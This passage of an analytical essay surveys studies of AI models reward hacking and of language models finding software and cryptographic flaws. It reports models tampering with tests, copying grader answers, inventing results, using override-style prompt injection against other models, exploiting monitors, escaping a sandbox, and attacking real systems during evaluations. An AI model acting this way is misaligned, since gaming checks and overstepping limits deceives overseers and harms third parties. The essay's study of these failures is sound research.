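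Training then strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Developers typically take a real software project, restore it to its state before a bug was fixed, and ask the model for a fix. If the project's tests pass, the model receives a reward, whether it repaired the bug or tampered with the tests. In 2025 Bowen Baker, who had worked on the hide-and-seek experiment, and colleagues at OpenAI published some of the reasoning their models wrote during training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints a passage in which a model proposes to "circumvent verify to always return true", so that a checking function would approve any answer. An evolutionary program-repair system had once passed its tests by deleting the files that held the correct output, but it found this exploit through random changes.

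### Counting every attempt

Researchers usually run each model on a fixed set of tasks and check every attempt, so these studies include the number of runs without cheating, a figure missing from the stories about simulated creatures.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published early figures on such cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but less than 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. On the research tasks, it could generally see the code that would score it.

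Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution. In a harder version, the models had more data to process and tighter limits, but the available shortcuts stayed the same. These are the rates for six of the models:

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder tasks |
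|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50 MB log. It listed the folder, found the grader's precomputed answers in a file, and copied them. This took two steps instead of the roughly eight an honest solution takes. In another run, R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the checker, found that it never loaded the small model, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

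*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counted how often models searched for answers that had been removed. When someone rewinds a project to an earlier date in Git, the tool programmers use to record changes, Git usually keeps the later versions, including the one with the fix. Gui deleted these versions, cut off the internet, and gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, with three runs each.

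Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a bug in the Linux kernel. It looked for newer versions of the code on the project's other branches and for deleted versions in Git's storage, tried to reach the kernel's website, and searched the disk for another copy. It wrote in its reasoning that this looked like a benchmark, in which the fix might still be present. It found nothing and went back to the task. No model searched for the answer on two of the 20 tasks, which were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a label to an image format.

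Gui's definition of cheating is broad enough to include listing the computer's installed libraries, which an honest engineer might also do. The models also differed a great deal. On the ten tasks from the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, two MiniMax models went looking on nine, while Kimi K2.7 did so on none, apart from a check of installed packages that Gui considers normal for that task.

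Gui found almost no cheating by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, only the same kind of package check. But Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, used a language model to review 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix. The two results may be compatible, because Gui counts a routine look through a project's history as honest, and that may be enough to find an answer that has leaked.

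According to Rogero, METR found a still higher rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR estimates how long a person would need to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that this estimate was 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

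Exploits are therefore routine in some settings and almost absent in others, so an overall average would mostly reflect which tasks and models the researchers chose.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Reinforcement learning seems to make models cheat more. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models from before and after this kind of training. The later model in each pair cheated 32% to 170% more than the earlier one. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, probably because developers use so many coding problems in training. Thaman's two DeepSeek models share the same initial training, and the one that went straight from there to reinforcement learning cheated far more. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate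 the effect of reinforcement learning.

Models also cheat more often when tasks are harder. Thaman's harder tasks took a median of 23 steps to solve honestly, up from 12. Thaman also linked tasks into chains and found that cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the model could not check for itself.

Results from METR's two sets of tasks suggest that access to the scoring system affects how often models cheat. When Thaman protected the grader's files, checked each step and limited what models could read, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate hardly changed.

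General instructions not to cheat do little to prevent cheating. Rogero reprints METR's results from changing the wording of a task. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original wording, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests small samples, so the differences may be due to chance. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often cheated after being told not to.

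Specific instructions work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit to avoid, every model cheated less often, except one whose rate was already low. Cheating almost disappeared in a task where models could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less in coding tasks where one of the tests was wrong. The researchers point out that developers outside the laboratory won't know every exploit to forbid.

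It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two studies in which they generally do, though one company's models are an exception in each. Rogero also lists a study in which more capable models cheat less.

### Searches built around a language model

Some evolutionary algorithms use a language model instead of random mutation. The model reads the best programs so far and writes new versions, which a separate program scores.

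In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used this method to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a company statement that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the check for correctness, so it could run very fast without giving the right answer.

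Wafer, a company that works on model-written kernels, describes another kernel that got past its checks. This one requested more of the chip's fast shared memory than was available, then read whatever was stored beyond the limit. The leftover data was sometimes close enough to pass. Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and requires the output to be identical, bit for bit. Like Thompson's circuit, the kernel depended on a physical state that nobody had specified. But a newer version of the chip's software rejects requests for more shared memory than is available.

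The largest published collection of such cases comes from mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon" but does not count the runs it affected.

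One cause was verifiers that checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a function has to stay positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

f(x) = 1 − 2 sin²(100πx)

equals 1 at every point tested and −1 halfway between them. It passes perfectly and breaks the rule a hundred times.

In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians wanted a quantity that would show progress at every step of a geometric procedure. Some early programs used a number in the input that counted the steps already taken, which changes at every step regardless of the geometry.

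Georgiev and colleagues also let evolved programs question other language models. In one game, the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap model that had been given it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but the right phrasing could make it state the function at the start of its answer. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could trick it into doing this. The researchers stopped this by restricting the model's answers to "yes" or "no".

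Another game was a logic puzzle. Three doors hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 in theory, but the cheap models playing the guards got confused by them, and the average was only $83. Later versions raised it step by step:

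| Approach to the guards | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Ask what the guard would say if asked about the prize | $83 |
| Ask the same thing in more careful wording | $93 to $94 |
| Ask the guard to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| Announce a system error and ask for truthful answers | $103 |
| Announce an override of all the guard's instructions | $110 |

The objective was money won, and nothing in it required the guards to stay in character.

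Training can produce a similar result without an evolutionary algorithm. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with a language model judging part of its work. The agent learned to fill its answers with text that looked like increasingly complex computer code. This overwhelmed the judge, which approved wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers solved the problem.

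### How new the exploits were

A dishonest programmer would know most of these tricks. Copying the answer, inventing results and changing how a program measures its own speed are older than language models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies two other tricks, called exit-code and conftest hacks, which use mechanisms programmers know well. A program can stop early and report success, and a configuration file can change how a testing tool behaves. Developers had publicly described the leftover Git history in 2025, a year before Gui's tests. Finds like these are at level 1 at most, and often surprised no one.

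Claude Opus 4.6 used one of the longest chains of familiar steps. According to Rogero, during a test of web research called BrowseComp, it sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from, found the encoded answers online and decoded them, like a student who identifies the source of an exam question and finds the answer key. Anthropic documented two successes and 16 failed attempts.

Georgiev and colleagues anticipated some of the loopholes in the mathematics problems. One problem asked for points and lines that meet as often as possible. A computer that rounds its numbers can't reliably tell whether a point lies exactly on a line, so they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates before running the search.

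Sakana's memory exploit, Wafer's kernel, the code-like text in *Gaia2* and the false override in the puzzle are harder to dismiss. A careful reviewer could have named the general danger in each case. Programmers have long guarded against reads beyond the end of a memory area, and researchers had shown by 2023 that language-model judges can favour an answer for irrelevant reasons, such as length. But probably no one could have predicted that code-like text would defeat the judge in *Gaia2*. The first three exploits are plausibly level 2 finds. The override is level 1, because people had been using such messages against language models for years.

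Nothing in this section reaches level 3, but some of the studies had little chance of finding anything that did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues created each opportunity to cheat, so they knew the exploits in advance. Thaman's software recognises six categories of cheating and may miss others. Thaman read 50 runs that the software had passed and found no cheating, but with a sample that small, the true rate of cheating among such runs could still be as high as about 6%.

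### Whether human writing narrows the search

We can expect a language model to use familiar exploits because it produces text that is likely given what people have written. It is far more likely to try a trick that programmers often discuss than one nobody has described. As with the hide-and-seek agents, reward can strengthen only what the model tries. Suppose a model tries a well-known trick once in 1,000 attempts and an unheard-of one once in a billion. In a million attempts, it will try the first about 1,000 times and almost certainly never try the second. Once the first trick earns rewards, the model will use it more and explore less.

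The puzzle fits this account well. Before the program began deceiving the guards, the model proposed in its notes a form of "prompt injection", a name people had already given to this attack. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding results that known ideas could already reach, and was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight.

Gui found that models from different companies used similar sequences of commands. Gui attributes the similarity to reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answers, but it could also come from shared human sources. Gui tested only finished models, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

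These targets were also easy to exploit. When the answers are in the next folder, a model can get them without trying anything stranger. The familiar exploits therefore show what a model does first, but much less about what it would do if every familiar route were closed. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its agents had used to fetch answers, the agents tried other commands, according to Rogero, but this was still a known method.

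The main reply to the argument is that a long search can move far from its starting point. Small improvements can add up, as they did in Thompson's circuit, to something the original model would almost never have written. The $83 question and the $110 override are several steps apart, and each step earned a little more. In *Gaia2*, the code-like text grew more complex as training continued. *Steering RL Training* reports a few cases in which a model learned to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch it cheating.

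This evidence shows that heavy training can adapt an exploit closely to a particular judge or monitor. That goes beyond copying a trick from a forum, though the general weakness was already known in every case. The higher cheating rates after reinforcement learning support the reply less strongly, because a model can cheat three times as often without using any new tricks.

A better test would block the known ways to cheat, continue training for a long time and look for cheating without relying on a list of known kinds. Researchers can already do the last part by comparing the visible score with one computed separately. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent can read, and in some versions edit, the program that scores it, while a separate evaluator recomputes the result on data the agent never receives. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a "hacking gap",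 the improvement in the visible score minus the improvement in the real one, each relative to a baseline. If the visible score doubles and the real one rises by 10%, the gap is 90 percentage points. A large gap can indicate a problem even if nobody can yet explain how the agent produced it. Overfitting, in which a solution works only on the examples the agent could see, also widens the gap, so researchers would still have to examine each case to see whether the mechanism was new.

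## Language models that search for security flaws

A model that cheats on a coding test attacks the scoring program to get a reward. Since about 2025, software makers, security companies and criminals have used similar models specifically to find ways into other people's software. These systems are the closest so far to the non-human attackers Schneier described, and by the summer of 2026 they had found enough flaws for people to start counting them by type.

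Language models search differently from fuzzers. A model reads a program's source code, guesses where the program might go wrong, writes an input to test the guess, and runs the program on it. If the code checks for four particular bytes, the model can read the check and supply them on the first attempt. It can also flag incorrect behaviour that causes no crash, if it can work out what the programmer intended.

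### What the counts measure

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably found with other flaws. Half of the first group and 26% of the second allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program of their choice on someone else's computer. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI is changing the "types and typical risk profiles" of the flaws people discover.

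Remote code execution is a consequence that a buffer overflow or any of a dozen other familiar mistakes can produce, so the percentages don't show new kinds of failure. They could be the same even if every flaw in both groups belonged to a class that programmers knew in the 1990s.

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google attributes the difference largely to researchers' choice of targets. They aim AI agents at critical infrastructure and seldom run broad scans. Google also warned that public data undercounts the flaws AI finds. Its risk ratings look less dramatic than the headline figure. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the other flaws, which leaves about 3% of each group for any higher rating.

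*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), from the security company Securin, sorts flaws by mechanism. It compares about 185 flaws publicly credited to AI with all 40,323 published so far in 2026, and with the 1,654 of those that had a published exploit. The mechanisms include memory corruption, such as buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, and injection, in which a program mistakes part of its input for a command.

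| Group of flaws | Memory corruption | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to AI | 50.1% or 57.7% | 4.2% or 3.8% |
| All published in 2026 | 18.4% or 19.0% | 23.0% or 20.1% |
| With a public exploit | 9.8% or 9.5% | 31.0% or 24.3% |

Each cell has two figures because the article gives one set in its summary and another in its main text, without explanation. It also says that AI-found flaws are five times as likely as others to have a public exploit, but the rates it gives, 15.6% and 4.1%, make that 3.8 times. As a vendor, Securin has an interest in persuading customers that these flaws need special attention. Still, both sets of figures show the gap between half and a fifth, which is far too large for a calculation error to explain.

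Verma concludes that AI systems are not just "humans but faster". That may be true, but the choice of targets could produce the whole pattern. Memory corruption is common in programs written in languages such as C, which include browsers and operating systems, and injection is common in web applications. Suppose that 60% of flaws in the first kind of program are memory errors, and 2% in the second. If 30% of all flaws come from the first kind, memory errors make up 19% of the total:

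0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2% = 19.4%

Now suppose someone runs a tool mostly on browsers and operating systems, so that 80% of its finds come from there:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2% = 48.4%

The share rises from a fifth to about half, even though the tool isn't biased toward any class. These inputs are invented, but they show that Google's explanation for its own figures could easily account for Securin's too.

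The two sides also disagree about whether attackers favour AI-found flaws. Securin found that attackers had used four of the 185 in its count, when the overall rate would predict about one. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* describes an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that AI-found flaws were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Securin's four cases are too few to outweigh that finding.

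Whatever the right percentages are, fuzzers have been finding memory corruption flaws for decades. The individual finds show better how new the mechanisms are.

### Two flaws in PHP

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language, fixed two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Wikipedia took some services offline until it could install the fix. The security companies Calif and Wiz had found the flaws with OpenAI, partly by using one of OpenAI's models.

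*Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) explains both flaws. In one, PHP marks a slot in an internal array as ready before it has finished filling the slot. If the program hits its memory limit at that moment, PHP abandons the request and cleans up, and the clean-up code treats whatever bytes are in the slot as a real value. In the other, a PHP process that serves many requests in turn keeps the address of memory that belonged to an earlier request. By the time the process uses the address, an attacker may have put something else there.

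The first flaw is a use of memory that the program has not properly set up, and the second is close to an ordinary use-after-free. Both types of flaw are old, and even the trick of interrupting PHP at its memory limit was not new. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces the trick to 2004, when Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable flaw of this kind and thought his exploit too dangerous to release.

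People may have noticed part of the problem before the model did. The flaws had been in PHP for decades, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a two-year-old bug that stumped human developers until researchers with AI built working exploits in two weeks. Somebody probably came across one of the bugs in 2024 without finding out what an attacker could do with it. If so, part of the AI's contribution was to show that a known oddity was dangerous. This was hard because the route from flaw to attack was, according to Wiz, "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Daubois (2026), a member of the PHP security team, confirms in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that one attack worked at the default memory limit on a common type of server, before any of the website's own code ran.

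The PHP flaws are therefore level 2 at most. They also show what people gain by recognising a class of flaw. Sebastian Bergmann, a PHP developer, turned what the two flaws had in common into a rule that software can check automatically. After PHP finishes a request, no surviving part of the process may keep an address that points into the memory the request used. Like Revizor's contracts, this rule specifies a forbidden outcome without specifying how it might come about. Two weeks after the fix came out, Bergmann was running a test to confirm a different bug when PHP crashed in an unexpected place. The check identified the variable at fault. The cause was another use-after-free, this time in code that handles time zones, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 (Bergmann, 2026, *The wrong crash*).

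Other finds from the same year are similar. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a 21-year-old use-after-free in a PHP function that had been "a literal vulnerability factory" for years. The Hacker News (2026) lists flaws that researchers found with OpenAI's models, including a 23-year-old use-after-free in the operating system OpenBSD, 34 flaws in its relative FreeBSD and 10 exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. The ages of the older flaws mean that a great many people had read or tested the code without seeing the problem, which is good evidence of level 2 but has no bearing on level 3.

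### Flaws that cause no crash

AI systems also find flaws other than memory corruption. An agent made by the company Hacktron AI found, without human help, that an outsider could make BeyondTrust's remote-access software run commands. The flaw was a command injection, in which the operating system runs text that should have been treated as data. This is an old class of flaw, and the well-known defence is never to build commands out of untrusted text. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

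In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. The target was a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Its two-factor authentication required a password and a second proof of identity, but the exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second step.

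Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes the flaw to a trust assumption that a developer had hardcoded. One part of the program enforced the second step, but another part contained an exception that bypassed it. Using the exception doesn't cause a crash, because the code runs as written. Google points out that fuzzers tend to miss errors like this because they look for crashes, while a language model can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code allows. It adds that the models still struggle with large companies' complicated permission systems.

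This find matters more to defenders than another overflow would, because it widens the range of flaws that automated search can reach. But this kind of find was new only for machines, since human reviewers have long found logic errors by reading code and asking what its author took for granted, and the standard catalogue of weaknesses has listed login bypasses for many years.

The claim that a model found the flaw is also less certain than it looks. Google had "high confidence" that AI had supported both the discovery and the exploit. The evidence it describes is in the exploit script, which had tutorial-style comments, an invented severity score and the tidy format of a textbook. Those are good signs that a model wrote the script, but a criminal could have found the flaw by hand and used a model only for the script.

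### The attack on HAWK

The best candidate for a new idea comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message came from a particular person and that nobody has changed it. A team including researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was being considered for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

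In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a grid in a form that hides how it lines up with a simple one, and anyone who works out the alignment can recover the secret key. The attack uses a symmetry of the grid, a way of moving it so that every point lands exactly where a point was before. For example, a sheet of squared paper looks the same after a quarter turn.

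Some symmetries of HAWK's grid are obvious and do not help an attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a less obvious one would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos found one and used it to reduce the number of possibilities an attacker has to search.

For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A computer doing a million steps a second would need just over three days instead of about 585,000 years. The versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack, because the number of steps still grows exponentially with key size. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and short keys were one of its main attractions.

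The human role was small. One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, supervised several copies of the model working together. The researcher mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. The model began with a long review of published work. The key idea came from two of the copies. One considered it but gave up too early, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) credits the model a little more cautiously, describing it as having "helped" to find the attack.

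The symmetry was new in the sense that nobody had exploited it before, but nearly everything else in the method was already known. Cryptographers had named exactly what to look for and proved that it would be useful, and the attack combines their existing tools without fundamentally new mathematics. The find is at level 2. It is probably the most impressive level 2 find in any of these cases, because specialists looking for exactly this kind of weakness had missed it.

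However, human cryptographers work in the same way. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to break SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard. Their attack recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Few people study problems like these, so years of official review can amount to a modest number of hours of careful work. A model that can read the whole literature and work on it for 60 hours may find flaws that reviewers missed without reasoning in a non-human way.

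### Candidates for a new technique

Anthropic's second result was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin is left. Since 2013 the best attacks on seven rounds had been meet-in-the-middle attacks. Roughly, the attacker computes part of the cipher in advance, stores the results in a huge table, and then works from the other end until a result matches an entry.

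One stage of the earlier attack had to try all 256 possible values of an unknown quantity and look each one up. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup replaces 256. It called this technique a Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other speedups the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors. The attack is still impractical because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages.

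The Möbius Bridge is a new technique that the model devised almost entirely by itself, but it is not a new class of attack by the test for novelty used so far. It improves one stage of a known type of attack, and AES's existing defence against that type, using more rounds, works just as well against the improved version.

Another result may turn out to be more unusual. It concerns LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of the rounds needs 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. An improvement that large suggests earlier researchers had missed something important about the cipher. In July Anthropic was still working out how far the attack extends, so it is too early to assign a level.

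Outside cryptography, one entry in The Hacker News list is a technique rather than a single flaw. The "HTTP/2 Bomb" overloads web servers from several makers, including Apache, Nginx and Microsoft, through the protocol that browsers use to request pages. A method that works on so many independently written programs is more interesting than another bug in one of them. However, its purpose is an ordinary denial of service, and many ways to exhaust a server's resources are already known. The name also recalls the "zip bomb", a small file that expands to an enormous size when opened, and security researchers had described a similar trick against HTTP/2 in 2016.

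### When models entered real systems

In all these cases, people had asked the models to find flaws in a particular target. In 2026, models also broke into systems that nobody had meant them to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. When the models could not reach the fictional company's computers, they found real targets on the internet.

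The models used familiar methods. Anthropic describes them as "basic techniques" and says the models exploited no complex vulnerabilities. It lists weak passwords, services that required no login, credentials on an exposed debugging page, and a standard injection attack on a database. In the most elaborate incident, Claude Mythos 5 noticed that the fictional company's instructions for staff included installing a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded it within about an hour. People had used misleading package names in the same way for years.

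The behaviour was more remarkable for its persistence. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number before it found an email provider that did not require one. A human contestant would almost certainly have stopped much earlier, because the effort required strongly suggested that the exercise had gone wrong. The incident fits Schneier's earlier argument that machines lack the context that makes people see a trick as out of bounds. It fits the idea of unimaginable attacks less well, because each step was ordinary.

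In September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic added a fourth incident and judged the first three more harshly. It had originally blamed operational mistakes and accepted the models' stated belief that everything was a simulation. It now concluded that the models had discounted good evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic considered this more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment.

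On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The find is level 2 because the flaw was unknown, and nothing in Anthropic's account of the incident suggests that the mechanism was new.

The incidents provide little evidence of what the Claude models would do against a well-defended target, because an attacker has no reason to invent a new method when an easy one works.

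### Why the finds look familiar

One explanation for this pattern is that the models favour known classes of flaw because they learned about security from what people have written. The AES work contains some direct evidence. Claude at first declined to try, on the grounds that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it to look for new ideas, but several hours later it was still searching for simple attacks. The next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher.

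The other explanation is that the bias comes from the people using the models, who ask for familiar flaws, can check them, and have names for them.

Google's records show attackers using language models to look for known kinds of security flaws. One attacker told a model to play an expert on routers and look for flaws that allow remote code execution before login. Others experimented with an add-on that supplies a model with lessons from more than 85,000 flaws that a Chinese website had collected between 2010 and 2016. A group called APT45 sent thousands of prompts about flaws that were already public. Google also thinks that much of the recent growth in attacks comes from hackers who study published fixes, possibly with AI, and exploit the flaws before victims install the fixes. These hackers don't need to discover a new class of failure. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month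 in 2026, up from 10.5 the year before, but the number that nobody had known about rose only from 8 to 11.

A language model's findings need to be checked, just as a fuzzer needs an oracle to detect when an input has triggered a bug. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because researchers could run the program and see whether it recovered the key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct, although the model had developed it in about a week. Software maintainers have much less time for each report, and many of the AI-written reports they receive have been false alarms or minor bugs. Even a correct report is easier to dismiss if it describes a mechanism nobody has heard of than if it identifies a buffer overflow on a specific line, which maintainers have an obvious way to test.

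The catalogues can also hide new kinds of flaws. Securin's percentages come from labels in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the list that Forward and colleagues used to classify glitches in Mario games. Whoever labels a flaw has to choose from the existing entries, so a flaw with a new mechanism usually ends up under the closest entry or a very broad one. When Forward and colleagues looked for glitches that didn't fit, a quarter needed new categories. Adding an entry can take years, even for a famous discovery. Researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018, but the list had no general entry for leaks of that type until 2024. If a model had found something equally new in June 2026, Securin's table would not show it.

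Nor would such a small sample be likely to contain one. New classes are very rare among human finds too. If one flaw in 10,000 belonged to a new class, which is probably generous, the chance of finding at least one among 186 flaws would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁶ ≈ 1.8%

So the absence of new classes from Securin's sample is almost no evidence that models are less inventive than people. It does count against the strong claim, which implies that a machine search should routinely find new classes. If even one in 50 AI-found flaws had a new mechanism, a sample of 186 would contain at least one about 98% of the time, and the people who wrote the fixes would probably have noticed, however the flaw was labeled.

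Both explanations are probably partly right, and the AES work comes closest to testing how much each contributes. The model and the cipher stayed the same while the instructions changed, and the results went from nothing to a new technique. That suggests people can get a model to try somewhat less obvious approaches by asking. But the technique improved a line of attack that human researchers had been developing for years, and Anthropic had chosen a target on which that line was well established.

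A more informative experiment would give a model a general rule, such as Bergmann's, without naming a class of flaw or supplying old cases to imitate. Experts would then examine every violation by hand and identify those that no existing defence would have stopped. Repeating the exercise with human teams would show whether the models found any stranger violations of this kind than people did.
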